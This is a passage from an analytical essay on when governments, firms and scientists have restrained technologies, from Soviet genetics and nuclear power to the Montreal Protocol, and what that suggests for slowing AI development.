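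Amodei wants to tighten the controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. A six-week delay uses up an eighth of a 12-month lead, or a quarter of a 6-month one, and several such delays would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. But Chinese leaders may be less willing to agree to a joint speed limit while the United States is trying to keep China behind.

Local limits on data centres have had no visible effect on AI progress. New York's pause on permits for the largest sites, which began in July 2026, leaves developers free to build in other states. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the power and land they used, and resumed approvals in 2022. Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, just across the Malaysian border, which became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in Asia.

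## Whether authoritarian governments restrain technology differently

Authoritarian governments have a clear advantage in restraining technology only in speed, and elected governments have sometimes acted just as fast. China, whose agreement a worldwide slowdown in AI would need, cut off power to large bitcoin mines within weeks. But a government also has to want the restraint, maintain it when it becomes expensive, and convince other countries that it is keeping its word.

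### Why a ruler might block a profitable technology

Rulers usually gain from new technology because they can tax the extra output. Acemoglu and Robinson blamed fear of revolution for the slow start of Russian and Habsburg railways, and they built a mathematical model to explain why some rulers block technology anyway. They assume that a new technology can make a ruler easier to remove. Factories enrich manufacturers who may want power for themselves, and they make it harder to predict where a revolt will start. A king with 10,000 soldiers can station 2,000 in each of five provinces he knows are restless, but if any of his 20 provinces might rebel, he has only 500 for each.

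Citizens might offer to compensate the ruler for the risk, but the ruler has no reason to believe them, because nobody could make them pay once the ruler had lost power.

In the model, the ruler allows or blocks a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that depends partly on luck. The average cost is µ, as a share of output, if the ruler has allowed the technology, and γ times as much if the ruler has blocked it. The chance of staying in power is:

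- ½ + µ for a ruler who allows the technology
- ½ + γµ − (α − 1) for a ruler who blocks it.

Any result above 1 counts as certainty. The term α − 1 lowers a blocking ruler's chances of keeping power, because citizens can get the technology by installing someone else. In the table, the technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1), and blocking it doubles the cost of removing the ruler (γ = 2). Revenue is 100 without the technology and 110 with it.

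| Invented figures | Competitive democracy | Threatened ruler | Secure ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of replacing the ruler (µ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of keeping power after allowing | 50 percent | 75 percent | 100 percent |
| Chance of keeping power after blocking | 40 percent | 90 percent | 100 percent |
| Expected revenue after allowing | 55 | 82.5 | 110 |
| Expected revenue after blocking | 40 | 90 | 100 |
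| Best choice | Allow | Block | Allow |

The elected leader has no built-in advantage to protect and would lose votes by blocking a technology that makes people richer. The secure ruler cannot lose power, so allowing the technology only adds revenue. Only the threatened ruler gains by blocking it, because a better chance of keeping power is worth more than a 10 percent increase in revenue. Even this ruler would allow a technology that raised output by more than about 14 percent.

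Income from the old order makes blocking a technology more attractive. Suppose the technology would raise output from 100 to 115, but the threatened ruler also draws 100 from land worked by serfs, which the technology would not increase. Looking one period ahead, the ruler can expect 170 from blocking (an 85 percent chance of keeping 200) and about 161 from allowing (a 75 percent chance of keeping 215). Acemoglu and Robinson think such income helps explain why Russian and Austrian landowners opposed industry more than British ones did.

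The model is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of how threatened a past ruler was. Acemoglu and Robinson classify the British aristocracy as secure and the Russian monarchy as threatened, but they admit that these judgments are speculative. Nicholas I held power for thirty years and ordered the Moscow railway over his ministers' objections, so a historian could just as easily call him secure. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a ruler might fear a technology than for predicting which rulers will.

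The model also assumes that citizens always want the technology, but many of the voters who stopped Austria's reactor were afraid of it.

### How public fear becomes restraint

In a liberal democracy, people who fear a technology can organise, publish what officials would rather hide, sue, and threaten to vote politicians out. Authoritarian governments can use censors and police to stop them from doing any of this. The Soviet Union shows the difference within one country, because it loosened its controls in the years after the April 1986 Chernobyl accident.

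After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government at first kept to its plans for more reactors. Once Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship, local campaigns against nuclear power spread, and officials abandoned a number of projects. Armenia's only nuclear plant closed in 1989, a few months after an earthquake killed some 25,000 people there. In August 1990 Ukraine's parliament, chosen that spring in its first competitive election, declared a five-year moratorium on new reactors. The accident gave people a reason to object, but they needed some political freedom before their objections affected policy. After independence, energy shortages led Ukraine to lift its moratorium in 1993 and Armenia to restart a reactor in 1995.

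A technology can also lose support when the dictator who promoted it falls. Jessica Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which people associated with the corruption of Ferdinand Marcos's government. The new government mothballed the plant two months after Marcos lost power in 1986. The Chernobyl accident happened during those two months, so the plant's link to Marcos was not the only reason for the decision.

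Authoritarian officials sometimes give way to public protest. In July 2013 people in Jiangmen, in southern China, marched against a planned uranium-processing plant, and the city cancelled it the next day. The protesters succeeded faster than most Western campaigners do. But they gained no law they could use against the next project, and officials could still build the plant elsewhere.

### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

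An authoritarian leader can also stop a field of research because of a belief few experts share. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, believed that plants could inherit changes their parents acquired from the environment, and he dismissed genes as a bourgeois invention. His promises of quick harvests and his attacks on established scientists appealed to Joseph Stalin. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943.

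*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the Soviet state imposed a full ban on genetic research after a meeting that Lysenko organised with Stalin's approval. The Soviet agricultural academy held the meeting in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Officials closed laboratories, rewrote textbooks and dismissed large numbers of biologists. Stalin died in 1953, but his successor Nikita Khrushchev also protected Lysenko, who lost his hold on biology only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. The restraint therefore lasted about sixteen years, though it weakened from the mid-1950s.

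The Soviet Union gave up useful technology as well as science. By the mid-1940s, farmers in the main American maize states had switched almost entirely to hybrid maize, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. Lysenko opposed the method, and Soviet farms adopted hybrids on a large scale only from the mid-1950s, after Khrushchev's government had bought seed from an Iowa farmer. Nobody can say precisely how much grain the country lost as a result, because collective farming also kept yields low. Soviet biologists also missed much of the first decade of research on the structure of DNA.

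Lysenko denied that genetics worked, so suppressing it was not restraint, which would mean knowingly giving up something valuable. The suppression shows how completely a government can halt a field when no independent court, journal or rival party can challenge the decision. Even so, the Soviet atomic programme kept a few geneticists at work in closed laboratories, because it needed to know what radiation did to living things.

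### Speed and local enforcement

Elected governments usually face more points at which a restriction on an industry can be blocked than authoritarian governments do. New York's bitcoin moratorium, for example, took months to become law. But a democratic executive can move quickly when it has, or believes it has, the legal power to act. After the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline about as fast as China stopped approving new ones.

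In 2013 German judges ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing. The ruling came too late to have much effect, because parliament had already passed a law closing the plant for good.

An authoritarian government also depends on local officials to carry out its orders. Chinese local officials owe their careers to their superiors, who have long judged them largely on economic growth. A factory or mine that pays local taxes helps an official look successful, so the official has reason to keep it open while reporting that it has closed. The central government may have trouble finding out, because it restricts the journalists and campaigners who would expose the deception. This helps explain why so much bitcoin mining survived China's national ban.

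Officials in democracies evade orders too, but they find it harder to hide. Local government in a democracy can also add restraint, by giving opponents more places to delay something the national government wants to build.

### Keeping a restraint that has become expensive

Veto points can delay a restraint on technology, but they can also protect it once it is in place. Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted since 1978 partly because the law required another referendum to undo it. China's leaders, by contrast, could allow the planting of genetically modified maize without a vote.

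Rulers who don't face elections often justify their power by pointing to rising living standards, which gives them a reason to drop any restraint that slows growth. China paused reactor approvals after the Fukushima accident but resumed them within two years. It has restrained bitcoin mining and genetically modified rice for longer, but it gave up little by doing so, so these cases are little evidence of whether the government would accept a large loss.

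Elected governments also fear slow growth, and several in Europe began to reverse their restrictions on nuclear power when energy became scarce. But Germany completed its costly nuclear phase-out even after losing Russian gas. There is no equally clear modern case of an authoritarian government knowingly bearing such a high economic cost for so long to restrain a technology. The Soviet ban on genetics lasted longer than Germany's final phase-out, but Soviet leaders did not knowingly accept its cost, because Lysenko told them there was none.

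### Whose promise others can check

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972.

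The United States had a much smaller breach of its own. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ordered the destruction of toxin stocks the next year, but people in the Central Intelligence Agency kept a small supply. They kept it secret for about five years, until a Senate committee with the power to summon officials started asking questions and the agency's director admitted it in 1975. Soviet scientists had no such committee to tell, and Soviet newspapers could not have printed their story.

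Outsiders can check some promises without the government's help. China agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions were rising again. The next year, they traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China by measuring gas that the wind had carried to South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell back.

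A democracy's promises are easier to check, but its next government may not want to keep them. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting its limits. Authoritarian governments therefore also have reason to worry about how long a deal with a democracy will last.

### Lobbies and the spread of technology

Individual cases can't show how common these patterns are. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) compared the spread of 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over two centuries. They reasoned that producers of an older technology have the best chance of holding off a new one that is only somewhat better. The telegraph had no close rival because it cut the time to send a page between New York and Chicago from ten days to five minutes, whereas the telephone had to compete with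 the telegraph. If lobbying slows technology, political systems that make lobbying easy should hold back telephones more than telegraphs.

The table gives the main estimates from Comin and Hobijn's 2006 draft, adjusted for income, schooling and electricity production. For most of the technologies the scale is logarithmic, so −0.71 means about half as much use.

| Change in political system | Effect where the technology has no close rival | Effect where it has one | Difference |
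|---|---|---|---|
| Military instead of civilian government | +0.29 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| One more point on a ten-point democracy scale | −0.11 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| One more point of legislative independence (scale of 0 to 3) | +0.14 | −0.18 | −0.32 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The one for democracy arises because more democratic countries adopted technologies without close rivals more slowly, not because they adopted those with close rivals noticeably faster. The result for legislatures also complicates any simple contrast between types of government. Independent legislatures are a normal part of liberal democracy, yet they were associated with slower adoption where a new technology threatened an older industry, perhaps because lobbying a legislature is more worthwhile when it has independent power.

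Comin and Hobijn's clearest example of military government is Japan between 1932 and 1945. Owners of older cotton mills persuaded the government to limit output, and from 1935 the rules idled more of the newest spindles than of the older ones. Japan caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s, then lagged behind again until 1960. War damage must explain part of that gap.

Comin and Hobijn say lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in the spread of technologies that have a rival, but they did not measure lobbying directly. When they relied only on changes within each country over time, the differences for democracy and military rule shrank by about half and lost statistical significance. Military governments make up only about 2 percent of the records, and neither China nor Russia is in the sample. The study is reasonable evidence that some authoritarian governments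 protect old industries from new ones, but much weaker evidence about restraint that begins with public fear.

### Regime type and nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of public fear. In *The National Politics of Nuclear Power* (2012), Sovacool and Valentine studied how nuclear programmes began in eight countries: the United States, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India, China and the Soviet Union. They found that all eight shared six conditions, including secrecy, central coordination and the subordination of opponents to political authority. Democracies could therefore push nuclear power through in much the same way as dictatorships. But all eight countries built reactors, so the comparison can't show whether these conditions were necessary.

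Studies of larger samples reach different conclusions. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012) examined 129 countries between 1965 and 2000 and concluded that they built reactors mainly to meet growing energy demand and secure their supply. *Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) covered 166 countries between 1960 and 2017 and found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power.

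In a closer look at 177 countries in 2017, the same team (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020, *Nuclear Power Worldwide*) counted 31 with working reactors, 37 potential newcomers that had signed at least one nuclear cooperation agreement, and 109 with no nuclear plans. They scored political freedom from 0 to 1. A country at the top of the scale had about 92 percent lower odds of being a potential newcomer, rather than having no plans, than an otherwise similar country at the bottom (coefficient −2.51, standard error 0.86). Among countries that already ran reactors, they found no significant link with freedom.

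Signing an agreement is easy for a government, and only 4 of the 37 were building anything. Russia's state nuclear company supplied three of those four, and Russian loans covered about 90 percent of the cost in Belarus and Bangladesh. The pattern may therefore reflect where Russia wanted influence as much as the weakness of local opposition.

Veto points may also affect the cost and duration of construction. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that giving more authority to regional and local governments raised the cost of power plants in democracies, and that the effect on nuclear plants grew with the level of democracy. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) reports that, worldwide, an increase of one standard deviation in this authority was associated with about 9.5 percent more construction time, or eight months for a typical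 large reactor. The association was no longer statistically clear when Benson compared only reactors of the same model, so differences in design might explain it.

Benson also describes an earlier study that found faster construction in both democracies and autocracies than in countries between the two. The estimates were too imprecise to show much, and they offer little support for the idea that authoritarian governments generally build faster.

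Governments of the same type have differed widely. France and the United States were both democracies, but France connected dozens of reactors to its grid while American utilities were cancelling theirs. Benson found that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China all built reactors much faster than the reactors' size and design would suggest. Japan was a democracy throughout, mainland China was never one, and Taiwan and South Korea started building under authoritarian governments that were later replaced by elected ones.

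## Conditions under which restraint held

The type of government only partly explains why some restraints held and others collapsed. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Who stood to gain | Who decided | Stage | Substitute | Chokepoint | Rivals | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early machines | Mill owners, farmers | Guilds, rulers, rioters | Early use | Hand work | None | Nearby towns | Up to 80 years (Saxon ribbon looms) | Displacement, delay |
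| Railways under autocrats | Investors, shippers | Rulers, ministers | Early use | Waterways, carts | Permits, capital | Foreign armies | 6 or 7 years (Austria, Russia) | Delay |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, later drug firms | Scientists | Development | None | Grants, plasmids | Other laboratories | 7 months | Delay |
| Supersonic airliners | Manufacturers | US Congress, FAA | Development | Ordinary jets | Subsidy, airspace | Concorde, Tu-144 | 53 years (overland ban) | Confinement, mostly because of cost |
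| Nuclear power | Utilities | Voters, parliaments | In use | Coal, gas, imports | Licences, large sites | Power exporters | 48 years (Austria) | Confinement |
| GM crops in Europe | Seed firms, exporters | Governments, supermarkets | Early use | Ordinary seed | Crop approvals | Growers in the Americas | 28 years | Confinement, displacement |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Clinics, a few couples | Governments, scientific bodies | Development | IVF, embryo screening | Clinics, patents | Clinics abroad | 29 years (cloning) | Halt so far (cloning), delay (editing) |
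| Bitcoin mining | Miners | China's leaders, New York's legislature | In use | None | Electricity | Miners abroad | 5 years (China) | Displacement |
| Artificial intelligence | AI companies, investors | Mostly the companies | In use, still developing | None | Chips, data centres | Other companies, China | Weeks to months | No clear effect yet |

Nine cases are too few to show how often a condition works, but one clear exception is enough to establish that restraint can hold without the condition, or that the condition doesn't guarantee restraint.

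### The AI Impacts studies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for such conditions in other cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Francis I would not qualify, because he feared for his own throne.

Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He also wrote companion studies of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them.

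| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | It would prevent most of the damage from warming |
| American nuclear power | $16 billion a year, plus up to 20,000 lives | Cheaper reactors would replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide | Vaccines would have arrived two to six months sooner |

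These estimates are rough, and some of the assumptions are generous. AI Impacts puts the direct saving from nuclear power close to zero if reactors replaced gas, which has mostly replaced American coal since 2010. The figure also depends on the assumption that better regulation could make reactors far cheaper, although safety rules caused only part of the rise in their cost.

Heninger of AI Impacts estimated that if challenge trials had shortened the pandemic by two months, they would have saved about 100,000 American lives, assuming deaths were spread evenly over 25 months. When he instead compared deaths before and after vaccines arrived, his estimate for the same two months fell to about 20,000. The philosopher Ben Bramble argued in Cato Unbound (2021) that challenge trials would have helped less than their supporters thought.

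### Gains that are hard to capture

Restraint should be easier when nobody in a position to act would receive much of the benefit. Geoengineering is a good example. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, at most 1 percent of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried to cool the planet could expect a backlash.

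The vaccine case is less clear. Heninger thought that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by selling two months earlier. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from his studies, casts doubt on this because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Its biggest reason for doubting that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. The real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

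Restraint has sometimes held even when the groups it affected had a lot to lose, as with German utilities and Chinese bitcoin miners. But the utilities received compensation, and the miners had no realistic way to resist.

The gains can also become easier to capture. Technology companies now sign deals with reactor developers, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). A company that needs electricity for its own data centres has a stronger reason to push for new reactors than a household that would breathe slightly cleaner air.

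### Early action and Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known problem of timing is Collingridge's dilemma, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018), but that controlling it later is slow and expensive. In his example, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause.

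*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects become visible only as people deploy and scale it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

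The recombinant DNA pause illustrates the first half of the dilemma, that harms are hard to predict while a technology is still easy to stop. Biologists acted early, when stopping delayed their work by only months, but the hazards they feared never appeared. But officials can sometimes test for a harm in advance if they know what to look for, as the Air Force did when it produced sonic booms over Oklahoma City years before anyone had built a supersonic airliner.

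Control can succeed even after a technology is established. Germany closed reactors that had run for decades, though at a high cost. Control usually becomes more expensive with time, but is impossible only in special cases, such as an AI model whose weights anyone can copy.

### How limits on deployment slow development

A limit on deployment can also stop a technology from improving, because sales pay for research and regular use produces evidence about safety. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition reduced the number of reactors built after about 1970, so builders had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. Reactors then stayed expensive, which discouraged further orders. Weak demand for electricity also reduced orders, so restraint caused only part of the decline in orders.

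The size of the effect depends on how much of the world's deployment stops. Suppose manufacturers have built 1,000 machines, sell 100 more each year, and cut the cost by 20 percent each time the total doubles. The table shows how long the next 20 percent cut would take if some countries banned the machine.

| Share of world sales banned | Machines sold per year | Years until the total doubles |
|---|---|---|
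| None | 100 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 90 | 11 |
| 80 percent | 20 | 50 |

A ban in one small market hardly slows development, because engineers keep learning from sales elsewhere. China's ban on bitcoin mining did not stop manufacturers from making much faster machines. European limits on GM crops did more damage to research because crops designed for Europe had no other market.

Limits on testing can be self-sustaining. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because opponents have blocked the experiments. The FAA's ban on supersonic flight caused a similar problem.

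Limiting deployment slows a technology much less when developers can learn from a related product or in private. Companies cloned pets and livestock, for example, while nobody could offer cloned children. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI, because companies may improve it with little deployment. In 2026, Anthropic's models were speeding up its own research while the company held back general releases, which supports that doubt. A long ban on sales would still slow AI companies by cutting off money for chips.

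### Visible harm

Accidents have preceded some of the fastest decisions to restrain a technology. Merkel's reversal on nuclear power, for example, is hard to explain without Fukushima.

The reaction to an accident bears little relation to the number of deaths. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, whereas coal smoke kills many people every year without a single memorable event. After Fukushima, France kept its reactors, while Germany, which already had a large anti-nuclear movement, closed its own. AI Impacts is unsure how far accidents cause restraint and how far they simply give existing opponents a good example. The German and French responses suggest that accidents are more likely to lead to restraint where opponents are already organised.

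### Substitutes and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of a substitute making restraint easier. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The main chemicals destroying it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were non-toxic, did not burn, and were used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics factories.

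The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, campaigned against restrictions. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how consumer pressure and an American ban on most CFC spray cans then left producers with too many factories. Inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade, and American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

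DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. It later estimated that substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the common CFCs, so only government action could create a market for them.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company supported international limits. It expected strict American rules anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. It could also hope for higher profits, because substitutes were hard to make and few companies could compete. Customers would barely notice the higher price, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

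The Montreal Protocol required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). The timing suggests that the science mattered, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had effectively made its choice in 1986.

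Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, shows that the companies that used CFCs also sped up the move away from them. Electronics manufacturers had called one CFC solvent essential, then switched to other cleaning methods or found that they could skip cleaning. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. This cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, so the treaty did not simply deliver the profits the company had hoped for.

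Economic pressure had shifted toward restraint, because the largest producers now stood to gain from it. Maxwell and Briscoe warn that climate change is different, because the cost of preventing it falls heavily on particular industries while the benefits are widely spread.

A substitute is not enough if competitors can keep using the original technology. Hand weaving did the same job as the ribbon loom, but towns that relied on it lost trade to Basel. Substitutes can also cause harm. Germany burned more coal than it would have if it had kept its reactors, and some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to use less. A substitute is not always necessary, as China's ban on bitcoin mining shows.

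### Rivals outside the agreement

The Montreal Protocol also dealt with countries that might have stayed out and sold cheap CFCs. The original text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to refuse new subsidies for exporting CFC technology to non-members. Members also planned to extend the import ban to products containing CFCs. Non-members could avoid the trade limits by showing that they followed the treaty's rules.

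Poorer countries needed another reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, and countries with growing demand for refrigerators saw no reason to pay for a problem that others had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund has approved about $4.5 billion for 144 countries since 1991 (Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*), or roughly $130 million a year. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Experts had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)).

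World production of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol exceeded 1.8 million tonnes in 1987. Compared with 1986, consumption was down more than 60 percent by 1995, 80 percent by 2000 and 99.7 percent by 2018 (Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer*). The treaty deserves much of the credit, because buyers had refused to pay for substitutes when they had a choice. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly, since CFCs stay in the air for decades. The WMO, the United Nations weather agency, expects the Antarctic hole to last until around 2066.

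Restraint can survive without control over rivals. Growers in the Americas gained from Europe's resistance to GM crops, but their cheap soya also made it easier for Europe to keep its restrictions. When Germany closed reactors, it could import electricity from its neighbours. Rivals threaten restraint most when they gain at the expense of those who hold back, as was the case for ribbon weavers and as AI companies believe is the case for them.

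### Chokepoints

China could close large bitcoin mines because it controlled the power supply. The Montreal Protocol was easier to negotiate because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production. By contrast, Basel's weavers could reconstruct a ribbon loom without needing a scarce part from anyone else.

A chokepoint helps only if whoever controls it wants to use it. The United States has used its control over AI chips to slow China, not its own companies. Inspectors also need to be able to recognise the restricted activity. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Human cloning has stayed stopped despite weak chokepoints, probably because so few people wanted it.

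### Agreement among the few who can do the work

A small group of experts can nearly stop a line of research without any law. Before 2006, climate scientists treated geoengineering as almost unpublishable, and only one or two papers on it appeared each year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay taking the idea seriously. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year.

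One respected scientist could break the taboo on publishing, but opposition to experiments lasted longer. AI Impacts found two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. It attributes this to scientific opinion, which influences funding, and to small campaign groups.

Opposition to geoengineering is weakening. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly present it as an emergency remedy. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million. Restraint can also fail because of one person, as when the scientist He Jiankui broke the agreement on embryo editing. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work for AI, because many people have already built careers in the field.

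### Regulators who take the blame

Officials have reason to be cautious if people blame them for approving something harmful but not for delaying something useful. American research on people needs approval from ethics committees called institutional review boards. Congress set up the system in 1974 after several scandals, including a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

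An ethics board can become infamous for approving an unethical trial but gets little credit when a trial leads to a medical breakthrough. Heninger argues that this imbalance made boards resist pressure for faster Covid-19 vaccines, even with billions or trillions of dollars at stake. No challenge trial for a Covid-19 vaccine took place until several vaccines had been approved through ordinary trials. Challenge trials were not banned, however, and researchers worldwide ran at least 60 of them on 25 pathogens between 1970 and 2018.

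Fear of blame leads officials to restrain a technology only when they have the power to refuse it and do not depend on its success. The FAA, for example, accepted a louder sonic boom when it was in charge of developing the American supersonic airliner. When both conditions hold, fear of blame can also block technologies that would save lives, as it did with the strep A vaccine.
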